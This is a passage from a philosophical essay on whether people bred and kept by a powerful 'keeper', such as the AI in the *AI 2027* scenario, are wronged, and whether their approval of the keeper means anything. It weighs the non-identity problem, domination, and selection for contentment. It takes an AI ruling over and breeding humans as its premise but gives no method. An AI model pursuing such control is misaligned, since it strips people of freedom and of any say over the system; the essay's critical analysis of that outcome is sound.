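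But an outcome can be worse than the alternative even if no particular individual is worse off. A pug that struggles to breathe is not worse off than if its breeder had chosen other parents, because then it wouldn't exist. Yet many people think the breeder should have chosen parents whose puppies could breathe easily. This argument requires judging that one population would be better off than the other, which is easier with breathing than with temperament.

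The objection also leaves out people who are already alive. Somebody who wants a child and can't get permission is worse off because of the policy. The objection may not cover gene editing either. If a keeper edits a single gene in an embryo, the child is arguably the same person who would have been born without the edit, so a harmful edit could harm her in the ordinary sense. With thousands of edits, it becomes doubtful that she is the same person, and nobody would call the creatures in *AI 2027* altered versions of particular humans.

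Finally, a person can be wronged by how others treat her even if she owes her existence to the same arrangement. A child born to enslaved parents might never have been born in a free society, but those who keep her enslaved still wrong her. If Sparrow is right about domination, people bred by a keeper would have the same complaint about its power over them.

### People who approve of their keeper

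Kept people might think their lives were good and resent anyone who called them pets. Normally their opinion would carry a lot of weight, because people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do. A visitor from the 18th century might be as horrified by our lives as we would be by theirs.

People's approval of their keeper is weaker evidence that the keeper is good if they would probably approve of a bad one too. Suppose that 80% of an unselected population would approve of a good keeper and 20% would approve of a bad one. One randomly chosen person's approval would then multiply the odds that the keeper is good by four. If selection for contentment raised those figures to 99% and 95%, the same approval would multiply the odds by only about 1.04. The creatures in *AI 2027* approve of everything, so their approval is no evidence of whether their keeper is good.

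Their enjoyment could still be real. If a good life is one that feels good, people who inherit a tendency to be content have better lives than we do, and it doesn't matter how they came by it. Anyone who also values knowledge, achievement or freedom will think these lives are missing something. This is an old disagreement about what makes a life go well, and evidence from captive animals can't resolve it.

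That evidence suggests that contentment might be incomplete. The junglefowl that researchers bred to be calmer still wanted to perch and dust-bathe. A keeper could similarly breed people who rarely complained but still wanted privacy, useful work or a say in how they lived, so their lack of complaint would be poor evidence even of how they felt.

Our evolutionary past has also influenced how much we approve of our own lives. If Wrangham is right that humans domesticated themselves, this may have made us more willing to accept social rules. That doesn't make inherited attitudes worthless, since everyone's attitudes have causes. But a keeper's influence would be easier to correct for than that of our evolutionary past. If the keeper wanted meaningful approval, it could ensure that people who disapproved of it had as many children as everyone else.
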